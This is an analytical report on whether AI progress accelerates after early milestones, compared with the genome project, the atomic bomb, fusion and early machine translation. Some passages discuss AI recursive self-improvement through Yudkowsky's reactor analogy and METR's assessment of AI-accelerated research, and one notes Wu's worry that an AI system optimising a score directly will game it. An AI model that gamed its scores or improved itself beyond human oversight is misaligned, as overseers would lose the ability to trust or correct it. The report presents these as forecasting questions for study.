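# Whether progress on hard AI problems accelerates after early milestones: historical analogies and hardware limits

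## The question and the terms it uses

Work on a hard problem usually produces some success long before a solution. Engineers get a machine to work once, finish a small part of a large job, or answer an easier version of the question. People often draw opposite conclusions from the same success about how fast the rest will come. In artificial intelligence (AI), this disagreement is almost as old as the field, and many AI forecasts now depend on which side is right.

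One view is that a first success removes the main obstacle, after which the remaining problems can be solved quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) applies this view to AI research in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, using mathematics as evidence. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel expects AI research to follow the same course, with AI matching the best human experts in every field by 2030.

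On the other view, a first success shows only that the easy part of the problem has been solved. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, argued for this in an October 2025 interview with Patel. Karpathy took a faultless ride around Palo Alto around 2014 in an early car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, and thought the technology was very close, but a decade later still called it unfinished. Karpathy attributes this to a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much work as getting to 90% did, and getting to 99.9% takes the same again. Kevin Kelly argues in the blog The Technium that each further nine also requires a new way of working, so nobody can reach it by doing more of what achieved the last one.

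### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that progress will "take off" after a milestone may mean any of these:

- **Progress will continue.** Later results will be better than today's.
- **The rate will rise.** The coming year will bring more progress, on some stated measure, than the past year did.
- **Faster hardware alone will be enough.** Machines that perform more operations per second will solve the rest with the methods people already have.

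Karpathy accepted that AI progress would continue but doubted that it would speed up. He expected AI to spread gradually through industry and said a discrete jump would have no historical precedent. Patel answered that growth can rise tenfold without any one decisive invention, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, when economic growth went from about 0.2% a year to 2%. Karpathy distrusted the early records but had no firm view.

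The rate of progress can also rise for reasons other than hardware. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main figures, which use a capabilities index, a single score that combines many AI benchmarks so that models from different years can be compared. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot fully check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

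*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports a steep acceleration at the company in 2026 and attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. Two companies therefore report a rising rate but give different causes, and the rise alone does not show how much hardware contributed.

### Three kinds of milestone

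A *proof of principle* is a demonstration that a system works at least once, under conditions its makers chose. Karpathy mentions a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Such a demonstration shows that the feat is possible, but not how much work remains, because nobody knows how much of the difficulty it covered. In 2014, Karpathy mistakenly treated a proof of principle as a nearly finished job.

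A *completed fraction* does support an estimate of the time remaining, because the size of the whole job is known. Suppose a team has finished 5% of an archive in two years. At a constant pace, the remaining 95% will take 38 years. If the finished total doubles every year, it will pass 100% in a little over four. The estimate depends on which growth assumption is right and on whether the remaining items are harder than the finished ones. Ray Kurzweil's argument from the Human Genome Project has this form.

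A *restricted version* is a full solution to a problem after somebody has removed part of its difficulty. Olympiad problems are an example, because each has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel recalls that in 2023 he asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would simply be a general intelligence. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. Patel now thinks Sanderson was right.

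Solving a restricted version of a problem is progress on the full problem only if the method still works without the restriction. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the assumption that it will the "first-step fallacy". The forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) depends on this point, because AI's results in mathematics come from problems whose answers a machine can check. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still cannot edit the podcast's videos. Patel argues that the forecast still holds because AI research is checkable too, since researchers can score a change by how well the resulting model predicts text it was not trained on.

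Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers there, objects that most of the work is in defining a score that a system cannot game. Patel replies that general improvements show up on many measures at once. Researchers built the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, to beat earlier systems at translation, and it turned out to be good at text and images generally. That is decent evidence that a good design carries over to other tasks. It is less relevant to Wu's worry about what happens to a score once an AI system optimises for it directly.

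### Acceleration depends on the measure

Acceleration here means a rise in the rate of progress on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the same facts can show slowing, steady or accelerating progress. Take Karpathy's nines and suppose each arrives after an equal interval:

| Measure | Start | After one interval | After two | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Slowing: falls by 9 points, then by 0.9 |
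| Base-10 logarithm of the error rate | −1 | −2 | −3 | Steady |
| Attempts per error | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Accelerating: rises by 90, then by 900 |

On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal differences, while on a logarithmic scale they represent equal ratios. The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone budgeting engineers' time under Karpathy's rule would use the logarithmic scale, because each step on it takes the same amount of work. A passenger probably cares about miles per accident.

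This problem arises repeatedly in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technological trends last updated in 2020. It measures a jump by the number of years by which a result beat the previous trend. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by two units a year and now reaches 800, then 100 years of progress took five, and the jump is 95 years. The size of the jump depends on the curve the analyst draws through the earlier points. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 when measured against linear or exponential curves, but none against a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential. For AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, AI Impacts tried the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no jump of more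 than ten years on any of them, though the trend was based on only two years of earlier contest data.

METR's chart, the best-known chart of AI progress, raises the same issue. It plots the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the values as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line on it means exponential growth, which is acceleration if progress is measured in hours but a steady rate if it is measured in doublings.

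The stronger claim is that the trend line has bent upward. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for task length has dropped from seven months to about three and a half, which raises yearly growth from roughly threefold to tenfold. Lee warned that the bend might be a statistical artifact, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Other measures make it less likely that the bend is purely an artifact. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four metrics with a straight-line trend from 2023 onward, using the logarithm of task length for METR's metric, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, two to three times as steep. Several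 other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

Sometimes one measure barely changes across a series of models while another rises. OpenAI tracks *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The reported figure is the average over text held back from training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this figure leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives both measures for three models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss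 of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's capabilities index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved in a huge leap. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern results from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out.

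Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI does not know where that floor is. Near the floor, progress will appear to slow even while each small reduction in loss brings a larger increase in ability. For example, if the floor is 0.6 and loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.65, the second improvement is half the size of the first, but both halve the remaining distance to the floor.

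### Search, and why possibilities multiply

The claim about hardware depends on how a fast machine works on a hard problem. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, gives an early description that is still useful. It describes problem solving as moving through a graph. Each point is a state of the system, each line is a permitted change from one state to another, and a solution is a path from the starting point to the goal, ideally the shortest.

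The sliding-tile puzzle fits this description well. Eight numbered tiles sit in a 3×3 frame with one empty square, a neighbouring tile can slide into the gap, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. A *search tree* for the puzzle has the starting position at the top, every position reachable in one move beneath it, every position reachable in one more move beneath each of those, and so on. *Brute-force search* works through the tree without using any information about which branches are promising.

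On the 3×3 board this is easy, since only 181,440 positions are reachable from any start. A program that examines a million positions a second can check them all in less than a fifth of a second. The same program would take four months on a 4×4 board, which has about 10 trillion reachable positions, and about 246 billion years on a 5×5 board. This growth is called the *combinatorial explosion*. Adding a row and a column to the 4×4 board multiplies the number of reachable positions by hundreds of billions. A machine a thousand times faster would cut the 4×4 search to three hours, but the 5×5 search would still take 246 million years.

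A *heuristic* is a rule for choosing which possibilities a search tries first or skips. A simple one for this puzzle adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper place. A tile two columns and one row away needs at least three moves, so the sum never exceeds the number of moves still needed. The program adds this sum to the number of moves already made and always continues from the position with the lowest total. It then finds a shortest solution while leaving most of the tree unexplored. People wrote this heuristic, but a program can also learn one from examples.

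Heuristics usually reduce the combinatorial explosion but do not eliminate it. Suppose the solution lies 40 moves deep and every position offers two continuations worth trying. The bottom row of the search tree then holds about a trillion positions. If a heuristic lowers the average number of continuations to one and a half, the row holds about 11 million, which is smaller by a factor of about 100,000. That factor grows with depth, whereas the speedup from a faster machine is the same at every depth.

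### Computing power, compute and algorithmic progress

*Computing power* is the number of operations a machine performs per second. *Compute* is the total number of operations spent on a task. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about three years to perform 10^26 operations, and a hundred such machines would need about twelve days. A company can therefore increase its compute by buying more chips or running them for longer, even if no chip gets faster, so growth in compute partly reflects growth in budgets.

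*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same result with less compute. The tile-counting rule is a small example. In language models, much of this progress seems to come from better preparation of training text. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the improvement in pretraining. Patel reports that the data explained more, mainly because of better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. Algorithmic progress also requires compute, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments. This study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, perhaps as much as $100,000.

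## Large projects after a first success: the genome, the atomic bomb and fusion

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year schedule for reading the three billion letters of human DNA. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long argued that information technologies improve exponentially, uses it to show that a project can be close to finishing when only a small fraction of the work is done. In his account (Kurzweil, 2007), critics complained halfway through that seven and a half years of work had produced only 1% of the sequence. At that pace, the other 99% would have taken more than 740 years. But the amount sequenced was doubling about once a year, and seven doublings turn 1% into more than 100%, so the project was on schedule.

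### The genome project's own figures

Kurzweil is right about the outcome, but the 1% figure looks wrong for that date. By October 1998, laboratories around the world had finished about 180 million letters, or 6% of the genome, and could finish about 90 million more a year. At that rate, they would have finished 4.5% by April 1998, the actual halfway point. The genome was probably 1% finished a year or two earlier.

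The fraction was also small partly by design. Researchers spent much of the early period mapping the chromosomes, because they needed the maps to put the sequenced pieces in the right place. The target in their 1993 plan was only 80 million letters by 1998, counting all organisms, and they sequenced 291 million. At the midpoint, they expected to finish on time and within budget, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint* (1998).

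Sequencing output then grew faster than a yearly doubling at first and slower than that later. The laboratories first used automated machines to produce a *draft*, which still had many gaps. People then turned it into *finished* sequence, with fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and no gaps that the technology of the time could close.

| Date | Finished | Finished and draft together |
|---|---|---|
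| October 1998 | 6% | about 10% |
| November 1999 | – | about a third |
| March 2000 | – | about two thirds |
| June 2000 | about 25% | 90% |
| April 2003 | 99% | 99% |

The figures for June 2000 and April 2003 cover only the part of the genome that contains genes. They come from *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by NHGRI, the American institute that led the work. The combined total grew ninefold in about two years, doubling every six to nine months. The finished share then took almost three years to go from a quarter to 99%, which is only two doublings. From October 1998 to April 2003, finished sequence doubled every 13 months or so on average, within the range of 11 to 13 months that Kurzweil gives for such trends. However, its growth was uneven, whereas Kurzweil describes these progressions as very smooth.

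At a conference in 2000, Robert Waterston, who ran one of the largest sequencing centres, gave two causes for the steep part, Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*. The laboratories had bought new and better machines, and a private company, Celera, had announced that it would sequence the genome too. A trend line drawn in 1997 would not have accounted for Celera's announcement.

The growth in the project's sequencing capacity can also be roughly split between better technology and bigger budgets. In 1998, finished sequence cost about 50 cents a letter. By November 2002, NHGRI reported a capacity of more than 1,400 million letters a year at under 9 cents each. Capacity had grown more than fifteenfold since 1998, while the price had fallen by a factor of between five and six. If both pairs of figures cover the same laboratories, the remaining factor of almost three came from spending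 more. Spending more worked because the job was easy to divide. Twenty centres in six countries could each take a different stretch of DNA, and a second machine did as much as the first.

The last part of the genome did not yield to this approach. The 2003 sequence still had just under 400 gaps, and NHGRI expected that closing them would take individual research projects and new technologies instead of more industrial-scale sequencing. That was a good forecast. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, an international group of researchers, published the first complete sequence of a human genome in 2022, nineteen years later, and added or corrected about 200 million letters, some 8% of the total. (The Y chromosome followed in 2023.)

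Sequencing had become much cheaper in the meantime. In *A genome story*, Francis Collins, who led the project, puts the cost of the first genome at about $400 million and the cost in 2010 at $9,500. The lower cost did not help close the gaps, because the cheaper machines read at most a few hundred letters at a time. Many of the gaps lay in regions where the same sequence repeats for thousands of letters. A short read from such a region fits equally well in many places, and adding more short reads does not solve this. The consortium needed instruments that could read tens of thousands of letters at once. Faster machines of the same general kind therefore took the project from a few percent to about 92% of the whole genome, and then almost no further.

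### Reading the genome and understanding it

Kurzweil's argument concerns reading the genome, but many people wanted the sequence for what it would reveal about disease, and progress on that is harder to summarise. NHGRI counted fewer than 100 known disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 in 2003, a clear acceleration. Common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease were harder to explain. By 2010 researchers had linked hundreds of genetic variants to them, but Collins conceded that most had weak effects and that much of the inherited risk was still unexplained. Five years after the draft sequence, the geneticist Maynard Olson was already hoping for another "lurch", according to McElheny in *The Human Genome Project +5*.

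Height illustrates the pattern well because it is easy to measure and researchers have studied it in very large groups. In 2010 the GIANT consortium, a collaboration on the genetics of body size, could explain about 10% of the variation in height using data from roughly 180,000 people. In 2022 it could explain about 40% in people of European ancestry, using data from 5.4 million people. A sample thirty times larger explained four times as much of the variation. These results are statistical associations, which often don't show what a genetic variant does in the body.

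In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this kind of difficulty the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They were disputing Kurzweil's forecast that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity", a period of change too fast to predict, by 2045. In the extracts on the page *Existential risk from AI*, they name neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research as fields in which discovery is irregular and does not steadily accelerate.

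The complexity brake affects AI only if AI depends on the science that the brake slows. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three possible sources of the necessary software in the argument: a detailed understanding of the brain, a copy of a brain, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected the brake to slow all three.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had answered a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks. The genome holds the instructions for growing a brain, and he estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of them relevant to the brain. He concluded that most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeating a limited number of patterns. He also argued that software improves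 as well as hardware, citing an optimisation benchmark on which better algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000 between 1988 and 2003, compared with a factor of 1,000 from faster processors.

The estimate of 50 million bytes limits how long the instructions are, but not how hard it is to work out what they do, since a short program can behave in ways that nobody can predict without running it. Biologists have had a near-complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still cannot derive all of the worm's behaviour from it. The complexity brake describes the work since then rather well.

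Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had already explained why the genome might be a misleading example. Sequencing was linear, with each million letters about as hard as the last. In other fields each gain is harder than the one before, and the post suggests, purely for illustration, that each 1% improvement might be ten times as hard as the previous one. If researchers' capacity doubled every year under that rule, it would take about 3.3 years to grow tenfold, so they would gain one percentage point every 3.3 years indefinitely. Progress would be linear because difficulty would grow exponentially along with capacity.

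The post's real example was speech recognition, where returns had been diminishing. That was a fair description in 2010, but it was soon out of date. On a standard test of telephone conversations, deep neural networks cut the error rate from about 27% to 18.5% in 2011, and Microsoft had reduced it to 5.9% by 2016. The difficulty had been partly due to the earlier method. An apparent limit on progress can disappear when researchers change methods, and the slowing trend can't be used to predict this.

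AI Impacts criticized Allen and Greaves for giving no measure of progress, which left readers unable to tell whether slow progress would still reach the goal by a given date. Now that measures are available, their essay seems about half right. Understanding of the brain has not grown rapidly. AI has still improved quickly, and the rate has risen on most of the measures that Epoch AI examined, because engineers took the third route and trained large networks without understanding either brains or the networks in much detail. Kurzweil was closer on AI, though the genome was not a good reason for his prediction.

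### The bomb and the chain reaction

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the barium came from uranium nuclei that had split. Within months, several groups had shown that each split, or *fission*, releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission and 31 months after Fermi's reactor started.

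A chain reaction has a sharp threshold. Physicists describe it with the *multiplication factor*, k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If a reaction starts with N neutrons, then after n generations it has N × kⁿ. Take a million neutrons and 1,000 generations:

- With k = 0.99, about 43 neutrons are left.
- With k = 1.01, there are about 21 billion.

A difference of 0.02 in k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, can grow over many generations into a nearly half-billion-fold difference in the number of neutrons. Fermi's team raised k by stacking similar layers of graphite and uranium, since a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. For more than fifty layers, the reaction died away whenever the team removed the outside neutron source. At the 57th layer, it could sustain itself.

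Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, has used Fermi's reactor since 2008 as a model of an AI that improves itself. In this model, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. When k is below one, each advance sets off a limited series of others, and the process fades unless people keep working on it. When k is above one, the process grows by itself. Yudkowsky argues that k can pass one without any great insight, just as another layer of the same material can be enough in a reactor. He argues that an observer who looks only at the size of the steps will not see this coming.

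The speed of growth depends on both k and how long each generation takes. Fermi's reactor ran at about k = 1.0006 and doubled its output roughly every two minutes. It was that slow only because a little under 1% of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds or even a minute late. Without those delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled about once a second. The equivalent delay for AI would be the time each research cycle spends waiting for things such as experiments, training runs or new chips.

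The analogy is weakest in assuming that k is constant. Neutrons are all alike, and early in a reaction the thousandth generation encounters the same uranium as the first, but researchers may use up the easy improvements. If k falls steadily from 1.01 to 1 over 500 generations, the total grows about twelvefold and then starts to shrink as k keeps falling, whereas with k fixed at 1.01 it grows 145-fold and keeps growing. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, made a different objection, that improvements have usually come in small pieces from all over an economy, so one system is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest by building on its own improvements. Whether k is above one in AI research today is an empirical question, and this report covers the evidence on feedback in AI research later.

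The Manhattan Project spent most of the 31 months building factories to produce enough uranium-235 and plutonium. The speed of the chain reaction, in which some 80 generations of neutrons take less than a millionth of a second, explains the explosion but had very little to do with how quickly the project finished. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the project's cost at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The money allowed its managers to pursue three ways of enriching uranium at once, and to make plutonium as well, without knowing which would work. When the scientists at Los Alamos realised in 1944 that their gun-type design would fail with plutonium, they reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a harder design, and tested it within about a year.

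Grace's survey, which covers explosive power among many other trends, lists four features that might explain why the atomic bomb was so far ahead of earlier explosives. Fission was a newly discovered phenomenon that released far more energy than chemical reactions can, the mechanism had a threshold, the project spent heavily, and people understood the possibility late, when it was already worth a huge effort. There were no decades of small, half-working atomic bombs because nobody had known to try, and by the time they did, a world war had made governments willing to pay.

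Apollo had money and known physics, as the atomic bomb project did, but no chain reaction. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had flown one astronaut in space, for 15 minutes. Astronauts landed on the Moon eight years later. The program relied on laws of motion that were nearly three centuries old, and NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget at its peak. Any acceleration came from this spending and ended after Congress cut it. Astronauts last landed on the Moon in December 1972.

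### Fusion, one doubling away

Fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones as fission does, looked like the natural next step. In 1952, only seven years after the first atomic test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, a device that got most of its power from nuclear reactions set off by fusion. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades.

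The distance to that goal has been known almost from the start. In the same year the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a fusion fuel has to achieve. The usual fuel is a hot gas, or *plasma*, of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their fusion produces helium nuclei, which stay in the plasma and heat it, while the plasma steadily loses heat to its surroundings. It keeps itself hot, or *ignites*, when the heating at least matches the loss:

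n² ⟨σv⟩ E / 4 ≥ 3nT / τ

Here n is the density of the plasma, T its temperature, and τ the *confinement time*, roughly how long it would take to lose its heat. ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the energy of each helium nucleus. Rearranging gives a condition on the *triple product*:

nTτ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ E)

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ at about 15 keV, or 170 million degrees Celsius. This figure ignores some losses, but it gives researchers a single number to aim for.

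*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion* (2022), by Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu, compiles the results of decades of experiments. The leading design has been the *tokamak*, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma. The triple product rose from about 5 × 10¹⁶ in the Soviet tokamak T-3 in 1969 to about 1.5 × 10²¹ in Japan's JT-60U in 1996. It therefore grew 30,000-fold in 27 years, doubling every 1.8 years, about as fast as computer chips were improving.

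So in 1996 tokamaks were one doubling from ignition. Anyone who applied Kurzweil's reasoning would have expected ignition around 1998. Thirty years later no tokamak has reached it, and none has exceeded JT-60U's triple product. The genome project was at least four doublings from completion in 1998 and finished them in under five years.

The main reason seems to be that, with the magnets then available, a better tokamak had to be much bigger, and the governments that could afford one chose to build a single machine together. In 2006 they signed the agreement to build ITER in southern France. Under the schedule announced in 2024, ITER will begin research operation in 2034 and run on deuterium and tritium from 2039. Researchers learned a good deal on smaller machines in the meantime, especially about holding a plasma for longer, but this did little to raise the record triple product.

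It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to physics and how much to money. Turbulence was a real scientific obstacle because it made plasmas lose heat faster than early theories predicted. But American planners warned in 1976 that a practical fusion power system might never be built at the lowest funding level they considered, and actual funding later fell below most of the paths in their plan. Fusion never had a program like the Manhattan Project, so nobody knows what one would have achieved.

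Ignition came first by a different method. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a fuel capsule the size of a peppercorn. NIF's managers had aimed to ignite a capsule by 2012 but fell far short. On 5 December 2022, a capsule released 3.15 megajoules of energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules the lasers had delivered.

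| NIF experiment | Energy released (megajoules) |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 0.17 |
| August 2021 | 1.3 |
| December 2022 | 3.15 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 |

The lasers delivered around two megajoules each time, so almost none of this fiftyfold rise came from a more powerful machine. Better capsules and finer control brought the fuel to the point where fusion heats it faster than it cools, and beyond that point small improvements had large effects. This is the kind of threshold behaviour Yudkowsky describes, but it arrived about a decade late. Yields were also erratic, and the team's next few attempts to repeat the August 2021 result gave at most half as much energy.

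NIF's milestone is also far from what a power station would need. Wurzel and Hsu distinguish *scientific gain*, which compares the fusion energy with the energy delivered to the fuel or its container, from *engineering gain*, which compares the electricity a plant produces with the electricity it uses. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and even the 2025 result released only about 3% as much energy, as heat rather than electricity. A power plant would need a far more efficient laser and several shots a second, while NIF fires about one a day.

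In 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. The nearest test of whether tokamaks can resume their old pace of progress is SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. Its magnets use ceramic superconductors that physicists discovered in the 1980s and that manufacturers have only recently learned to produce as long tapes. Stronger magnets allow a smaller machine because fusion power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power from the same volume. The company installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets in January 2026 and at that time planned to switch the machine on in 2027. If SPARC works, fusion's renewed progress will owe a lot to advances in superconducting materials, which came from outside fusion research.

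### What separates the fast cases from fusion

Physicists understood the basic fusion reactions before the Second World War, and fusion research also had a threshold and a well-defined distance to the goal. These features therefore do not distinguish it from the genome and atomic bomb projects.

The cost of one more attempt does look important. A sequencing centre could buy another machine and have more DNA sequenced within weeks. A tokamak produces nothing until it is complete, and each generation has taken longer than the last. AI research is somewhere in between. A small experiment takes hours, but the largest training runs are so expensive that a company can afford only a few. The bomb fits this pattern less well, because its factories were also expensive, but the government built several kinds at once instead of waiting to learn from one before starting the next.

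Money matters in all four cases, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. Governments and companies spend more when they think success is near, so rapid spending is partly a result of good prospects and partly a cause of them. Apollo suggests that spending does a lot to improve prospects. Fusion is not a clear test of this, because its funding and its rate of progress slowed together.

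The remaining difference is what people accepted as finished. A bomb has to work only once, at any price, and fusion met that standard quickly too, with the hydrogen bomb. A fusion power station has to run for decades and compete with gas and solar power. The genome project's leaders declared it complete in 2003 with about 8% of the genome missing, which was reasonable because the missing part seemed to contain very few genes. If they had insisted on the full sequence, the project would have taken 32 years instead of 13, and it might now be a standard example of how the last few percent take the longest.

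Four cases are weak evidence, and these four are not a random sample. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded spectacularly, and fusion because it is known for its delays. Large projects that progressed steadily and finished about when expected rarely become analogies. An author can also choose the explanatory features after seeing the results, and with about as many features as cases, some combination will always fit. The cases can still rule out simple rules for predicting the time remaining from the progress so far, because a project that is 6% complete can be less than five years from the end, and one that is a single doubling from its goal can still be there thirty years later.

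## AI successes that were followed by long delays

AI has a longer record of forecasts with dates attached than most fields. After early successes in machine translation, general problem solving and driverless cars, leading researchers or executives predicted roughly when a finished system would arrive. They were wrong by years for cars and by decades for the other two.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. The *New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page. Linguists at Georgetown University had designed the rules, and IBM had supplied the machine and the programming.

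According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), the system's dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. The program used six rules to choose between the equivalents and sometimes to swap the order of two words. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program printed "angle" if the next ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

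The rules could depend only on neighbouring items. The demonstration used more than 60 sentences, with no negatives, questions or compound sentences. Journalists were most impressed by about 20 sentences on general topics, but the linguists had written dictionary codes specifically to make those sentences translate correctly.

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Bar-Hillel (1953), who had organised the first conference on machine translation, had already said he thought accurate, fully automatic translation was impossible in the near future. Dostert's group received money for a full-scale project in 1956, studied the demonstration's coding scheme for a few months and abandoned it.

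By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worldwide were working full time on machine translation, up from about three in 1952. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, concluded that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. The paper's appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gives the famous example of a boy who is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, a fact they cannot get from the grammar or the surrounding words.

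Colleagues suggested giving the machine the necessary knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he thought was a fantasy because people can infer an unlimited number of facts that nobody has written down. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, even in the long term.

The American agencies funding the research then asked for an outside review. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a National Academy of Sciences committee, found that nobody had produced a usable machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was about to. The committee's chairman, Pierce (1965), gave the example of Georgetown, where the output still needed human editing after eight years of work. The editing made it slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. According to Titus (1967), the committee recommended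 that the government stop funding machine translation and support more theoretical work instead. Most American funding soon ended. Hutchins thinks it was unfair of the committee to compare later systems with the 1954 output, which had needed no editing only because its makers had chosen the sentences.

The method that eventually worked was very different. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM gave up handwritten grammar and estimated the probability of each translation from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Google launched a statistical system in 2006 and began replacing it in 2016 with a neural network, which made about 60% fewer errors on several major language pairs in Google's own tests. Today's language models translate ordinary prose between major languages about as well as many professionals, and they correctly handle Bar-Hillel's playpen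 example. He was right that the machines of his time lacked encyclopedic knowledge, but he thought machines could never have it, and language models have since learned something like it from their training text.

### General problem solving

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program, the Logic Theorist, that could prove theorems in elementary logic. It worked backwards from a theorem, looking for statements that would imply it, and used heuristics to decide which to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of mathematical logic. One of its proofs was arguably more elegant than the original, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018). Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current position with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. If it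 could not take that step yet, its next goal was to make the step possible.

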